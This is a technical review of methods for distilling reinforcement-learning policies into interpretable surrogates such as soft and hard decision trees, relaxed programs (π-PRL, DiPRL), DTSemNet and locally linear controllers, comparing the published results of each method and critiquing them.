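Training starts with collecting states and the teacher's outputs in them. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) recorded 750 CartPole episodes from a DQN teacher and kept 148,452 examples, with equal numbers for each action. It used these recordings alone and left DAgger for future work. A soft tree can replace CART in the DAgger loop, and because it learns by gradient descent, each round can start from the previous round's weights.

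Next, one has to choose the target T(a) that the tree should reproduce in each state. The simplest target is the teacher's action, with a probability of 1. A teacher trained with PPO already provides a probability for every action. A DQN provides action values, which a softmax can convert:

T(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The temperature τ determines how much of the difference between action values the targets preserve. In the VIPER example, the two actions have values of 200 and 198 when the pole is nearly upright, and 200 and 10 when it is about to fall. At τ = 10, the targets are 0.55 and 0.45 in the first state and almost exactly 1 and 0 in the second, so they carry some of the information in VIPER's weights. If τ is very small, the targets in both states become plain action labels and lose this information.

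The loss compares each leaf with the target and weights the comparison by the probability of reaching the leaf:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_a T(a) log Q_ℓ(a)

This is the loss Frosst and Hinton describe in words. Their printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative sum, so the verbal description is the one to implement.

The gradient shows how a gate learns. At the root, the loss is p L_left + (1 − p) L_right, where L_left and L_right are the average losses of the leaves on each side. A small change in the root's weighted sum changes the loss at the rate

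β p(1 − p)(L_left − L_right)

Gradient descent therefore shifts the state toward the side whose leaves predict the teacher better. For a lower node, the rate is this one times the probability of reaching the node, so deeper nodes get a weaker signal. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an undecided gate and 0.0099 for a gate at 0.99, so a gate that becomes sharp too early almost stops learning, even if it sends states the wrong way.

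One can instead apply the loss to the averaged output, −Σ_a T(a) log π(a | x), but then one leaf's good prediction can offset another's bad one. Suppose two leaves each have a probability of 0.5, and one gives the teacher's action 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The averaged output is 0.5 and its loss is 0.69. The leaf-by-leaf loss is 1.20, because the second leaf is badly wrong on its own. The leaf-by-leaf loss suits a tree that will act on its most likely leaf, and the averaged loss suits one that will average its leaves' outputs. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Measured from target to prediction, it differs from these losses only by a constant that depends on the teacher, so it gives the same gradients.

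One must also fix the depth before training. With R state variables and O actions, a full soft tree of depth d has

(R + 1)(2^d − 1) + O × 2^d

parameters. A depth-5 tree for LunarLander, with eight variables and four actions, has 407, and each further level roughly doubles the number.

Frosst and Hinton found that training often stalled with some nodes sending nearly everything to one side. They added a penalty that keeps both branches in use. For each node, α_i is the average share of its states that it sends left:

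α_i = Σ_x P_i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P_i(x)

Here P_i(x) is the probability that state x reaches node i. With d_i as the node's depth and λ as the overall strength, the penalty is

C = −λ Σ_i 2^(−d_i) [½ log α_i + ½ log(1 − α_i)]

The bracket contributes 0.69 when a node splits its states evenly and 2.31 when it sends 99% to one side. The penalty weakens with depth because an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom of the tree. Few states in a training batch reach these deeper nodes, so Frosst and Hinton estimated α_i with a running average, using a longer window for deeper nodes.

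In control, an uneven split can be right even at the root. If the pole is about to fall in 2% of the recorded states, the most useful test may be one that separates those states from the rest, and this penalty discourages such a test. It makes sense to try several values of λ and compare the resulting trees by return. A separate penalty can make each gate easier to read by pushing it to concentrate on a few variables.

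Gradient descent then updates all the gates and leaves together on small batches of examples.

### From classification to control

Frosst and Hinton tested whether a network's outputs make better training targets than the original labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when they trained it on the labels and 96.76% when they added the network's predictions to the targets. The network itself reached 99.21%, so this distillation closed about half of the gap. On a dataset of letters, distillation raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, which closed only about 17% of the gap to the teacher, an ensemble of networks with 95.9% accuracy. These results support the use of soft targets, but they come from classification, where one wrong answer doesn't change the next input.

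Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) applied the method to reinforcement learning by distilling a neural policy for the Mario AI benchmark, a platform game, into soft trees of fixed depth. They then inspected the weights at each node to see which inputs led to which actions. Nowé, one of the coauthors, presents these weights in a later talk, *When RL and Control meet* (2025), as a way to see which regions of the game state matter. Coppens and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and Dahlin and colleagues cite it as a case where the distilled trees performed worse than the teacher.

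Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a controller with a few meaningful inputs. In *Distill2Explain*, they distilled a DQN that charges and discharges a home battery based on the electricity price, the battery's charge, household demand and solar output. Their trees did about 20–25% better than rule-based controllers, but they hardened the trees before use, so this result doesn't show what the soft form adds. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead trains soft trees directly from rewards, with no teacher.

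### Soft and hard trees from the same teacher

In the most direct comparison, Dahlin and colleagues trained soft trees and ordinary CART trees of depths 2 to 9 on the same recordings and ran each tree for 100 episodes.

On CartPole, the teacher always earned the maximum return of 200. Soft trees of depths 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 matched this return within the margin of error, and hard trees matched it at every depth except 3. The smallest hard tree with a mean return of 200 had six parameters, while the smallest such soft tree had 52. The soft tree of depth 9 agreed with the teacher more often than any other soft tree but didn't match the teacher's return. Dahlin and colleagues measured agreement on an even grid of states, and they note that good controllers may rarely visit many of them.

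A hard tree with three tests already solves CartPole, so a soft tree cannot improve on its return. MountainCar is slightly harder. The DQN teacher's return was −154, well below the −105 of the teacher that Vasić and colleagues used. The best soft tree, of depth 5, had a slightly lower mean return than its teacher, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Hard trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly beat the teacher, and they beat soft trees of the same depth. Soft trees deeper than 5 also agreed less with the teacher, probably because they overfitted, while agreement kept rising with depth in hard trees.

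The soft tree still appears smaller, with 190 parameters against a reported 330 for the hard tree of depth 7. But the 330 looks wrong, because Dahlin and colleagues count two parameters per test, and a binary tree of depth 7 has at most 127 tests, or 254 parameters.

The soft trees failed to complete the third task, CarRacing, which has images of 96 × 96 pixels as its input. Hard trees of depth 16 or more matched the DQN on single tracks. One likely reason the soft trees failed is that each node needs a weight for every pixel. Even a tree of depth 5 would have about 286,000 weights, and the recordings for a single track contained at most 3,320 frames. The hard trees' success is less impressive than it looks, because the car started every episode from the same place on the same track, so a deep tree could do well by memorizing the lap.

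### Cascading trees

A soft tree often has to repeat the same decision in several branches. A good rule for LunarLander might first calculate how far the craft should tilt and how hard it should push upward, then choose an engine from those two numbers. An ordinary tree needs a separate copy of the engine choice under each branch of the first calculation.

*CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) avoids the copies with a cascading decision tree, which is two soft trees in a row. Each leaf of the first tree holds K linear functions of the state instead of action probabilities. The second tree takes the values of these functions as inputs and chooses the action. All the leaves of the first tree share the same second tree.

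M oblique tests on R variables need an M × R matrix of weights. If all the tests depend on the same K features, that matrix is the product of an M × K matrix and a K × R matrix, which together have fewer entries when K < MR/(M + R). For 15 tests on eight variables, the factorization saves weights if K is at most 5. If the tests don't share K features, the factorization makes the tree less expressive as well as smaller.

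Ding and colleagues trained soft trees and cascading trees on 10,000 episodes per task. The episodes came from hand-written heuristic controllers, so this was imitation but not distillation from a neural network. On CartPole, every tree reached the maximum return of 500 before hardening. The smallest was a plain soft tree of depth 2 with 23 parameters, while the cascading trees had 38 to 64.

It did on LunarLander. The returns are for trees before hardening, and the two depths given for a cascading tree are those of its first and second parts.

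| Tree | Depth | Parameters | Agreement with the heuristic | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 4 | 199 | 85.4% | 58 ± 246 |
| Soft | 5 | 407 | 87.6% | 191 ± 144 |
| Soft | 6 | 823 | 88.7% | 193 ± 161 |
| Soft | 7 | 1,655 | 88.9% | 194 ± 139 |
| Cascading | 2 + 2 | 116 | 88.2% | 107 ± 191 |
| Cascading | 2 + 3 | 144 | 88.3% | 169 ± 169 |
| Cascading | 3 + 2 | 216 | 90.4% | 200 ± 124 |
| Cascading | 3 + 3 | 244 | 90.4% | 173 ± 125 |

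With about 200 parameters, the cascading tree reached a return of 200 and the soft tree reached 58. But a soft tree with 407 parameters reached 191, and the spreads in return are far larger than that 9-point difference. The cascade seems to reduce the number of parameters needed without raising the best return a soft tree can reach.

Ding and colleagues don't report the heuristic's own return on LunarLander, so we can't calculate what share of it the trees kept. They also didn't train an ordinary hard tree on the same examples. Their hard trees are converted soft trees, and the conversion itself can lose much of the return, as Marton and colleagues also found.

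In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues trained cascading trees directly with PPO, in three runs per setting. On CartPole and LunarLander, the cascading trees learned faster than plain soft trees and reached higher final returns, though they sometimes learned more slowly than neural networks. One tree trained on CartPole learned features close to a weighted sum of the pole's angle and angular speed. This is similar to a known heuristic that pushes the cart right when three times the angle plus the angular speed is positive.

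### Growing the tree one node at a time

A full soft tree spends as many nodes on easy regions as on hard ones. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, grow the tree only where it differs from the teacher:

1. Train a single soft node on all the recorded states.
2. Divide the states between its two leaves.
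3. Find the leaf whose action probabilities are furthest from the teacher's.
4. Turn that leaf into a new soft node and train it only on the states that reach it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree has the permitted number of nodes.

The teacher was a DQN that set a simulated heat pump to one of five power levels based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. Its reward penalized discomfort and electricity costs. Van Puyvelde and colleagues trained the teacher and trees on two months of data and tested them on another 14 days. They compared full and asymmetric trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes.

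With enough nodes, the asymmetric trees came closer to the teacher's daily reward than full trees of the same size. Their training was also more stable. In a full tree, a small change near the root can change which states reach every node below it, while the new method keeps the upper nodes fixed.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues harden each node after training by keeping only its most heavily weighted variable. They report rewards only for the hardened trees, and only as box plots, so there is no way to tell from the study how much of the teacher's return a soft tree keeps. They also don't compare their method with an ordinary hard tree. This is a serious omission because the method grows a tree greedily and ends up with one variable per test, which is very close to what CART produces. CART can also grow the tree at whichever leaf most needs splitting. The asymmetric method may therefore improve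 on full soft trees without improving on CART.

### Signs of a bad fit

Unused branches are easy to detect, because α_i stays near 0 or 1. A soft tree of depth 6 with an unused branch at the root is effectively a tree of depth 5. Raising λ or starting with a lower β usually gives the gate a chance to use both branches again. Before changing either, one should check whether the rarely used branch handles a rare but important group of states.

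A gate can also get stuck near 0.5, and the balance penalty won't detect this. A node that sends half of its states firmly left and half firmly right has α_i = 0.5, but so does a node that outputs 0.5 for every state. The average of max(p, 1 − p) over the states distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first node and 0.5 for the second. If every gate in a depth-5 tree outputs about 0.5, each leaf has a probability of about 3%, and choosing the likeliest one is close to arbitrary. A large difference in return between the averaged tree and the likeliest-leaf tree is another warning sign.

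Explanations can differ between seeds even when the trees imitate equally well. Ding and colleagues measured the distance between the weights of soft trees from different runs on LunarLander. Two trees with the same settings were 0.50 apart on average, while a trained tree and a random one were 0.92 apart. The trained trees were 0.84 from the heuristic they had imitated, so they had copied much of its behavior without recovering its rules. Ding and colleagues conclude that imitation with such trees is unsuitable for explaining the original controller.

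Their distance measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because swapping a node's left and right branches and reversing the signs of its weights changes the distance but not the policy. However, they also compared how strongly each tree's output responded to small changes in each variable, which such a swap doesn't affect. These responses still differed considerably among three trees with accuracies between 95.9% and 97.9%. Before using a soft tree to explain a teacher, one should train several and keep only the explanations they share.

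Finally, a soft tree's apparent gain over a hard tree may disappear when the hard tree has more leaves. Equal depth is a poor basis for comparison because a soft node has many more parameters than an axis-aligned test. With the 17 state variables of HalfCheetah, each soft node has 18 parameters, so the 31 nodes of a depth-5 tree have 558. An axis-aligned test has two, the variable and the threshold, so a hard tree with the same number of parameters has 279 tests. The soft tree should therefore be compared with a hard tree with 280 leaves as well as one with 32.

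## Turning soft trees and relaxed programs into hard rules

Hardening turns a trained soft tree, with its blurred oblique tests, into an ordinary tree that people can read. Silva and colleagues give the usual procedure in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*:

1. At each node, keep the variable with the largest weight and drop the others.
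2. Divide the node's threshold by that weight, so that the test compares the variable itself with a number.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a definite yes or no.
4. Give each leaf the one action it rates highest.

### What hardening does to one node

Suppose a trained node tests whether 0.9x + 0.8y > 1. Hardening keeps only x, which has the larger weight, so the test becomes x > 1/0.9, or about x > 1.11. In the state (0.5, 1), the weighted sum is 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25, so the original test is true. The hardened test is false because 0.5 is below 1.11, so the state goes down the other branch and may get a different action.

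Many other states switch branches too. If x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the original test is true in 34% of states and the hardened test is never true, so every leaf on the "true" side becomes unreachable. This happens because the procedure removes y's contribution without adjusting the threshold of 1, which allowed for it. One could first replace y with its average of 0.5, so that the test becomes 0.9x + 0.4 > 1, or x > 0.67. This reduces the disagreement with the original from 34% to about 22% of states. Some disagreement remains because a vertical boundary can't match a diagonal one.

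The written procedure also picks the largest signed weight, when it should pick the largest absolute one. In the CartPole rule that Vasić and colleagues extracted, all four weights are positive, from 2.18 for the cart's position to 25.33 for the pole's angular velocity. A soft node could equally well learn the same rule with left and right swapped and every sign reversed. The largest signed weight would then be −2.18, so the hardened test would use the cart's position, which has the smallest absolute weight of the four. Dividing by a negative weight also reverses the inequality, so the code has to swap the branches. Since weights depend on units, it makes sense to multiply each weight by its variable's standard deviation before comparing them.

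### How much return hardening loses

Silva and colleagues trained soft trees with PPO, without a teacher, and then hardened them. They did the same with soft rule lists, in which the "true" branch of every test leads straight to an action. The table shows the mean return of the best model of each kind.

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Soft rule list | Hardened rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
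| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 |
| LunarLander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | 84.5 | −78.4 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

On LunarLander, hardening turned a tree that did slightly better than the network into one that did far worse. The trees for the wildfire task lost little performance when hardened. In this task, drones follow two fires that always spread from southeast to northwest, and the hardened tree checks how far north and west they are. Tests of one variable probably suit this task, whereas landing requires combining tilt and speed.

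The hardened trees beat ordinary trees that Silva and colleagues fitted to recordings of their best models. But those ordinary trees are a weak baseline, since they scored only 66 on CartPole, which Bastani and colleagues solved with a single test. A soft tree hardened to single-variable tests has the same form as a VIPER tree, so it makes sense for anyone with a teacher to fit a VIPER tree of the same size and keep the hardened tree only if it scores higher.

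Hardening a soft tree's branches can lower its accuracy even when the tests keep all their weights. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, hardened soft trees that use small neural networks as tests and compared their accuracy before and after on eight classification datasets. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at 98.1%. On SensIT, it fell from 84.2% to 76.4%, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.3 to 10.3 points. This suggests that hardening greatly reduced the accuracy of some trees and barely affected others, so it is worth hardening trees trained from several seeds and measuring each one.

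### Blends of programs

A program can be relaxed much as a tree can. π-PRL (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) learns programs in a small language directly from rewards. A program is either an action or a statement of the form "if condition then action else program". Each condition compares a weighted sum of state variables with zero. Every program is therefore a chain of if–else statements, and the only structural choice is where the chain stops.

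During training, π-PRL uses all the permitted lengths at once:

π(a | s) = p₁ π₁(a | s) + p₂ π₂(a | s) + … + p_D π_D(a | s)

Here π_d is the program of depth d, p_d is its weight, and D is the maximum depth. Sigmoids replace the true-or-false conditions, so gradient descent can adjust both the conditions and the weights. Unlike the gate weights in MoËT, the weights p_d are the same in every state.

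After training, π-PRL keeps the program with the largest weight, deletes the others, and replaces the remaining program's sigmoids with thresholds. If three programs have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, deleting two of them removes 60% of the blend in every state. The remaining program was trained only as part of the blend, so π-PRL then fine-tunes it with its structure fixed.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) measured the return at each stage and proposed DiPRL, which makes the blend settle on one program during training. They ran three seeds per task, and neither method had a teacher.

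| Task | π-PRL, blend | π-PRL, extracted | π-PRL, fine-tuned | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 ± 479 | −849 ± 627 | −444 ± 916 | 724 ± 52 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 ± 180 | −506 ± 105 | −224 ± 226 | 220 ± 76 |
| Pusher2D | −82 ± 3 | −103 ± 1 | −80 ± 1 | −79 ± 2 |
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 ± 0.32 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |

In HalfCheetah Hurdle, a running robot has to clear hurdles, and in Ant CrossMaze, a four-legged robot has to get through a maze. Fine-tuning used half of the training budget on these two tasks but recovered only about a third of the return lost in extraction. On average, it recovered all of the loss on Pusher2D and on DoorKey, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door.

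DiPRL's program received less reward than the π-PRL blend on Ant CrossMaze, but the blend is not a readable program. DiPRL's robot also ended closer to the goal, at an average distance of 1.76 units compared with 2.79 for the blend.

Hu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning fails because extraction leaves a program with too few branches to express a good policy. This explanation fits the results on MountainCar, where the final π-PRL programs had an average depth of 1.3 and a return of −172, while DiPRL's had an average depth of 3.7 and a return of −111. But it doesn't fit those on HalfCheetah Hurdle, where both methods' final programs had an average depth of 1.7 and DiPRL's return was over 1,100 points higher.

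### How much of VIPER's gap DiPRL closes

On the discrete tasks, Hu and colleagues also trained a PPO network and distilled it with VIPER into trees of depth 6 or less. The gap closed on LunarLander is

(260 − 164) / (283 − 164) = 96/119 = 81%

and on DoorKey it is

(0.95 − 0.55) / (0.97 − 0.55) = 0.40/0.42 = 95%

These are large gains, but little of the LunarLander gain comes from how DiPRL hardens its programs. After fine-tuning, π-PRL scored 257 there and closed 78% of the gap. It closed only 26% on DoorKey, so a smoother transition to one program seems to have helped much more on that task.

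The LunarLander figure also depends on the size of the plain tree. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, and Panda and colleagues found that VIPER needed more than 1,300 to perform about as well as their own trees on this task. DiPRL's real advantage may therefore be the small size of its programs, which had an average depth of 4.3 on LunarLander. The scores of the three VIPER trees also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 54. If their true mean were one standard error higher, at about 196, DiPRL would close 74% of the gap.

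On Acrobot and MountainCar, VIPER's distilled trees had returns of −68 and −97, better than the −80 and −111 of DiPRL's programs. On HalfCheetah Hurdle and Ant CrossMaze, the PPO network itself had returns of −780 and −657, so expressing results as a percentage of the gap to it would mean little.

### DiPRL's entropy penalty

DiPRL uses the same blend as π-PRL but penalizes its entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread over the programs:

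H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_D log p_D)

The entropy H of the weights over D programs is zero when one program has all the weight and log D when all programs have equal weight. Training maximizes return while subtracting α(H − 0.1 log D) from the PPO objective to push H below a target of 0.1 log D. The coefficient α starts near zero, rises while H is above the target, and falls when H is below it. Training can therefore compare the programs early on, before the penalty strongly favors putting all the weight on one.

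A fixed α was less reliable than an automatic one. With α = 0.01, the return on DoorKey fell from 0.62 to 0.13 after extraction. With α = 0.5, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.91, but the LunarLander programs were poor. With the automatic α, the return on DoorKey stayed at 0.95 and the return on MountainCar rose from −113 to −111.

The target can also be too strict. When Hu and colleagues set it to zero, the mean return on DoorKey was 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.43, probably because some runs settled on a bad program too early.

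### The bound on the loss from deleted programs

The argument for the penalty starts from a standard identity that compares two policies. Let J(π) be a policy's expected return when a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value, and let Q be the action values under the blend π. For the extracted policy π̃,

J(π̃) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[Σ_a (π̃(a | s) − π(a | s)) Q(s, a)]

The average E is over the states that π̃ visits, with later states discounted in the same way.

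Call the weight of the surviving program p_max, and let m = 1 − p_max be the total weight of the deleted ones. Extraction moves this weight m to the survivor, so the sum over actions becomes

m × (Q_keep − Q_del)

Q_keep is the expected action value when the surviving program chooses the action. Q_del is the corresponding average for the deleted programs. If the two never differ by more than Δ, then

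|J(π̃) − J(π)| ≤ Δm/(1 − γ)

Entropy limits m. H is the average of −log p_d over the programs, and no term in this average is smaller than −log p_max. So H ≥ −log p_max, which gives p_max ≥ e^(−H) and therefore

m ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H

Putting the two results together,

|J(π̃) − J(π)| ≤ ΔH/(1 − γ)

On LunarLander, π-PRL's entropy H before extraction was about 0.51, or 0.284 of the maximum for six depths (log 6 = 1.79), so extraction could delete up to 40% of the weight. DiPRL's entropy was 0.002 of the maximum, which allows less than 0.4%. The bound on how much extraction changes the return is loose, because the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 at γ = 0.99, and it doesn't measure how good the surviving program is.

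### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers the deletion of programs but not the replacement of sigmoids with thresholds. In the derivation, the surviving program π̃ still uses the sigmoids it had in the blend. The program that someone would read or verify uses thresholds, so the full change is

J(thresholded) − J(blend) = [J(thresholded) − J(π̃)] + [J(π̃) − J(blend)]

and the bound limits only the second bracket.

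The first bracket can be large, as it was on HalfCheetah Hurdle. The entropy of the π-PRL blend there was already down to 0.004 of the maximum, so extraction deleted at most about 0.7% of the weight, but the return still fell by 1,100 points. Hu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a nearly settled structure can still be unstable under hard thresholds. Their theory therefore probably doesn't explain this failure, which is one of the two most dramatic in their experiments.

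The same identity gives a bound for thresholding, though they don't derive one. A thresholded program follows one branch at each condition. Let q(s) be the probability that the version with sigmoids follows exactly the same branches. It is the product of the larger branch probability at every condition on the path. Thresholding moves the remaining probability, 1 − q(s), to that path. If the branches' values differ by at most Δ′, then

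|J(thresholded) − J(π̃)| ≤ Δ′ × E[1 − q(s)] / (1 − γ)

where the average is over the states that the thresholded program visits. With four conditions that are each 90% certain, q is 0.9⁴ = 0.66, and thresholding moves 34% of the probability even if H is zero. At 99% certainty, it moves only 4%.

DiPRL's penalty acts on the program weights and does not directly sharpen the sigmoids. Ordinary training may sharpen them anyway, which would explain why DiPRL lost so little performance in extraction on DoorKey and MountainCar. This is easy to check by recording the average of 1 − q(s) on the thresholded program's own runs. If the average is high, one can make the sigmoids steeper during training, while the conditions can still adapt.

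### Writing a hard tree as a network

Another approach is to train a tree with hard tests from the start. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) does this with DTSemNet, a neural network that makes exactly the same decisions as a hard oblique tree.

Each test in the tree computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The state goes right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. DTSemNet scores each leaf by adding up the absolute values of all the test results, then subtracting the absolute values of those that contradict the leaf's path. No result contradicts the path to the leaf that the state reaches, so that leaf always has the highest score.

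For example, take a tree with a root test and a second test on the root's left side. In some state, the root's result is −2 and the second test's result is +0.5. The tree goes left and then right. The absolute values sum to 2.5, and the leaves score as follows:

- left, then right: no contradictions, so 2.5
- left, then left: contradicts the second test, so 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0
- right: contradicts the root, so 2.5 − 2 = 0.5

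The network uses only sums and the function max(0, z), so ordinary gradient descent can train it. With discrete actions, each action's score is the highest score among that action's leaves. PPO samples actions during training, as it does with any network, but the highest-scoring action is always the one the hard tree would take, so no hardening step is needed after training.

This reduces flexibility, because the user must choose the tree's depth and assign an action to each leaf before training. The tests are also oblique, so the result is exact but harder to read than a tree of single-variable tests.

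In the 2026 paper, a hard tree of height 8 trained on the ordinary labels reached 96.2% accuracy on MNIST, nearly two points more than Frosst and Hinton's soft tree of the same depth, also trained on labels alone. The experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that much of a soft tree's advantage over CART comes from oblique tests and joint training rather than from blending its leaves. DTSemNet could also replace CART in the DAgger loop, since predicting a teacher's discrete action is a classification task, but the reinforcement-learning experiments don't test this because they train DTSemNet directly.

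### Why the reported results for DTSemNet disagree

Panda and colleagues report that DTSemNet matches or beats neural networks on every control task they tried, using five seeds per task. But it fails on several in the tables of Hu and colleagues.

| Task | Panda and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 327 ± 120 |
| Acrobot | −82.5 ± 1.1 | −79.0 ± 0.7 |
| LunarLander | 252.5 ± 3.9 | 257.6 ± 8.9 |
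| MountainCar | not tested | −200.0 ± 0.1 |
| DoorKey | not tested | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | not tested | −4,790 ± 22 |

The results agree on Acrobot and LunarLander and conflict only on CartPole. A tree with one oblique test can solve CartPole, so DTSemNet can represent a good policy there. The large spread over three seeds suggests that training failed in some runs. Hu and colleagues used DTSemNet's original code with its default policy settings, while Panda and colleagues chose a height for each task, so unsuitable settings are the most likely explanation.

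The scores on MountainCar and DoorKey mean the agent almost never reached the goal. Both tasks give almost no useful reward until it does, so the problem may be poor exploration rather than the form of the tree. Hu and colleagues describe an extra reward for progress during training on MountainCar. The comparison would be unfair if their DTSemNet runs didn't receive it, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they did. A fair test would use the same rewards for both methods and put equal effort into choosing their depths and settings.

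The claim that DTSemNet matches neural networks also depends on which networks it is compared with. Panda and colleagues gave their networks the same number of parameters as the trees. For a LunarLander tree of height 5, that is 279 parameters (31 tests with nine each). DTSemNet scored 252.5, above the 245 of this very small network but below the 283 of the well-trained PPO network of Hu and colleagues.

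### Hard splits with approximate gradients

A version of the original problem returns with continuous actions, where DTSemNet gives each leaf a linear function of the state and takes its output from the chosen leaf alone. A small change in a test usually leaves the choice of leaf unchanged, so the gradient for the tests is zero.

The 2024 version avoids this problem with a straight-through estimator, which uses hard choices to compute the action but computes the gradient as if those choices were smooth. Hardening loses no return, because the tree already acts as a hard tree throughout training. But the gradient is that of a slightly different function, so an update may not improve the hard tree.

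Panda and colleagues show the effect in a small experiment. They copied all the weights of a known tree except the two at its root, and trained those two to reproduce the tree's outputs. With the straight-through estimator, the two weights converged to the wrong values. On a regression dataset with 384 input variables, training with the estimator also produced a tree in which most leaves received very few examples, and only eight received more than 180 each.

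Their 2026 version starts by blending the outputs of the four highest-scoring leaves, then reduces the number to one in stages. On the same dataset, 20 leaves then handled more than 180 examples, and the prediction error fell from 1.45 to 1.09. They call the method approximation-free because each stage uses the true gradient of its own blend. Going from two leaves to one still changes the function, so they freeze the tests at that point and retrain the leaves.

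In control, the difference was small. The return rose from 277 to 282 on continuous LunarLander and from 315 to 325 on BipedalWalker, a task with a two-legged robot. Using the estimator at every node may lower the return more. DGT, which does this with oblique trees, had a return of 184 on discrete LunarLander, compared with 252.5 for DTSemNet at the same tree height. The two methods were nearly equal on CartPole and Acrobot. ICCT, which also relies on such gradients, repeatedly hardens a soft tree during training and has linear functions in its leaves.

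SYMPOL trains its axis-aligned trees with a straight-through estimator. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes the result as reinforcement learning "without information loss". SYMPOL does avoid the loss from converting a soft policy into a hard one, but its gradients can still be biased, as Panda and colleagues argue. They did not include SYMPOL in their control experiments, so those results don't show how much the bias harms its performance.

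### Refitting the tree after every update

DTPO, the method of Vos and Verwer, never takes a gradient through the tree at all. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the tree for 10,000 steps and use the rewards to estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected.
2. Compute how the action probabilities in each visited state should change to increase the return.
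3. Fit a new regression tree to the changed probabilities with a greedy method like CART.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective, and otherwise return to the old one.

The leaves hold action probabilities during training, so a small hardening step remains, which sets each leaf to its most probable action. DTPO tests a hardened copy of the tree every ten rounds and returns the best one, so the choice of final tree accounts for any loss from hardening.

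Each round rebuilds the tree from the latest data, so if a batch misses part of the state space, the new tree can lose the rules learned for that part. This is why the batches are so large. A run of 1,500 rounds uses 15 million steps, while Hu and colleagues trained their CartPole networks with 2 million.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER using trees with at most 16 leaves. On CartPole, DTPO's tree had a return of 494 and VIPER's 367, but VIPER's DQN teacher had reached only 306, so the gap reflects a weak teacher as well as a good direct method. On a two-action version of Pendulum, the teacher was strong, with a return of −154, and VIPER's tree reached −207 while DTPO's reached only −628. Direct training doesn't depend on a teacher, so it also can't benefit from a good one.

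## Dividing the state space among simple local controllers

A tree may need far fewer leaves if each leaf holds a small controller, usually a weighted sum of the state variables, instead of a constant action. Suppose the teacher's action is x + y, with x and y between 0 and 1, and the surrogate must stay within 0.1 of it. A constant leaf can cover only a rectangle in which x + y varies by at most 0.2, and the largest such rectangle is a square with sides of 0.1. The tree therefore needs at least 100 constant leaves, while a single leaf with a linear controller can match the teacher exactly.

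The saving is smaller for curved policies but still considerable. A surrogate needs either 50 constants or four straight lines to match an action of x² to within 0.01. Straight lines save little when the teacher mostly switches between two extremes, such as full force left and full force right, because its action is already constant over large areas.

### Borders and rules

Designing such a surrogate means choosing how to divide the state space into regions and which controller acts in each. A tree divides the space with a sequence of tests. A prototype method stores a list of points and assigns each state to the nearest one. A learned gate scores all the controllers and picks the one with the highest score, as in SMOSE and in the hard mixtures of trees from MoËT.

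Inside a region, the controller can be a constant, a sparse linear rule that uses only a few variables, or a full linear rule that uses them all. On HalfCheetah, which has 17 state variables and six torques, a constant controller needs six numbers per region. A sparse rule with two variables per torque needs 18, plus a record of which variables it uses, and a full linear rule needs 108. Ten regions with full linear rules would need over 1,000 coefficients.

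### Regions around the nearest codeword

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, distill a network into full linear rules. A point called a codeword represents each region, which consists of all the states closer to that codeword than to any other. Mathematicians call such regions Voronoi cells. The method adds and removes them as it learns:

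1. Start with one linear controller, and use the first observed state as its codeword.
2. Run the teacher for an episode. Give each state to the nearest codeword, and store the state and the teacher's action in that region's buffer.
3. Fit each controller to its own buffer by gradient descent on the squared difference between its action and the teacher's.
4. At regular intervals, go through the latest episode again and track each controller's average error since the path entered its region. If the average passes a threshold at a state far enough from the codeword, make that state a new codeword with a new, randomly initialized controller. Empty the buffers of the neighboring regions, because their borders have moved.
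5. Also at intervals, compare each controller with its neighbors. If none of their coefficients differ by more than a set amount, delete one controller and its codeword.
6. In the last episodes, keep the regions fixed and only fit the controllers.

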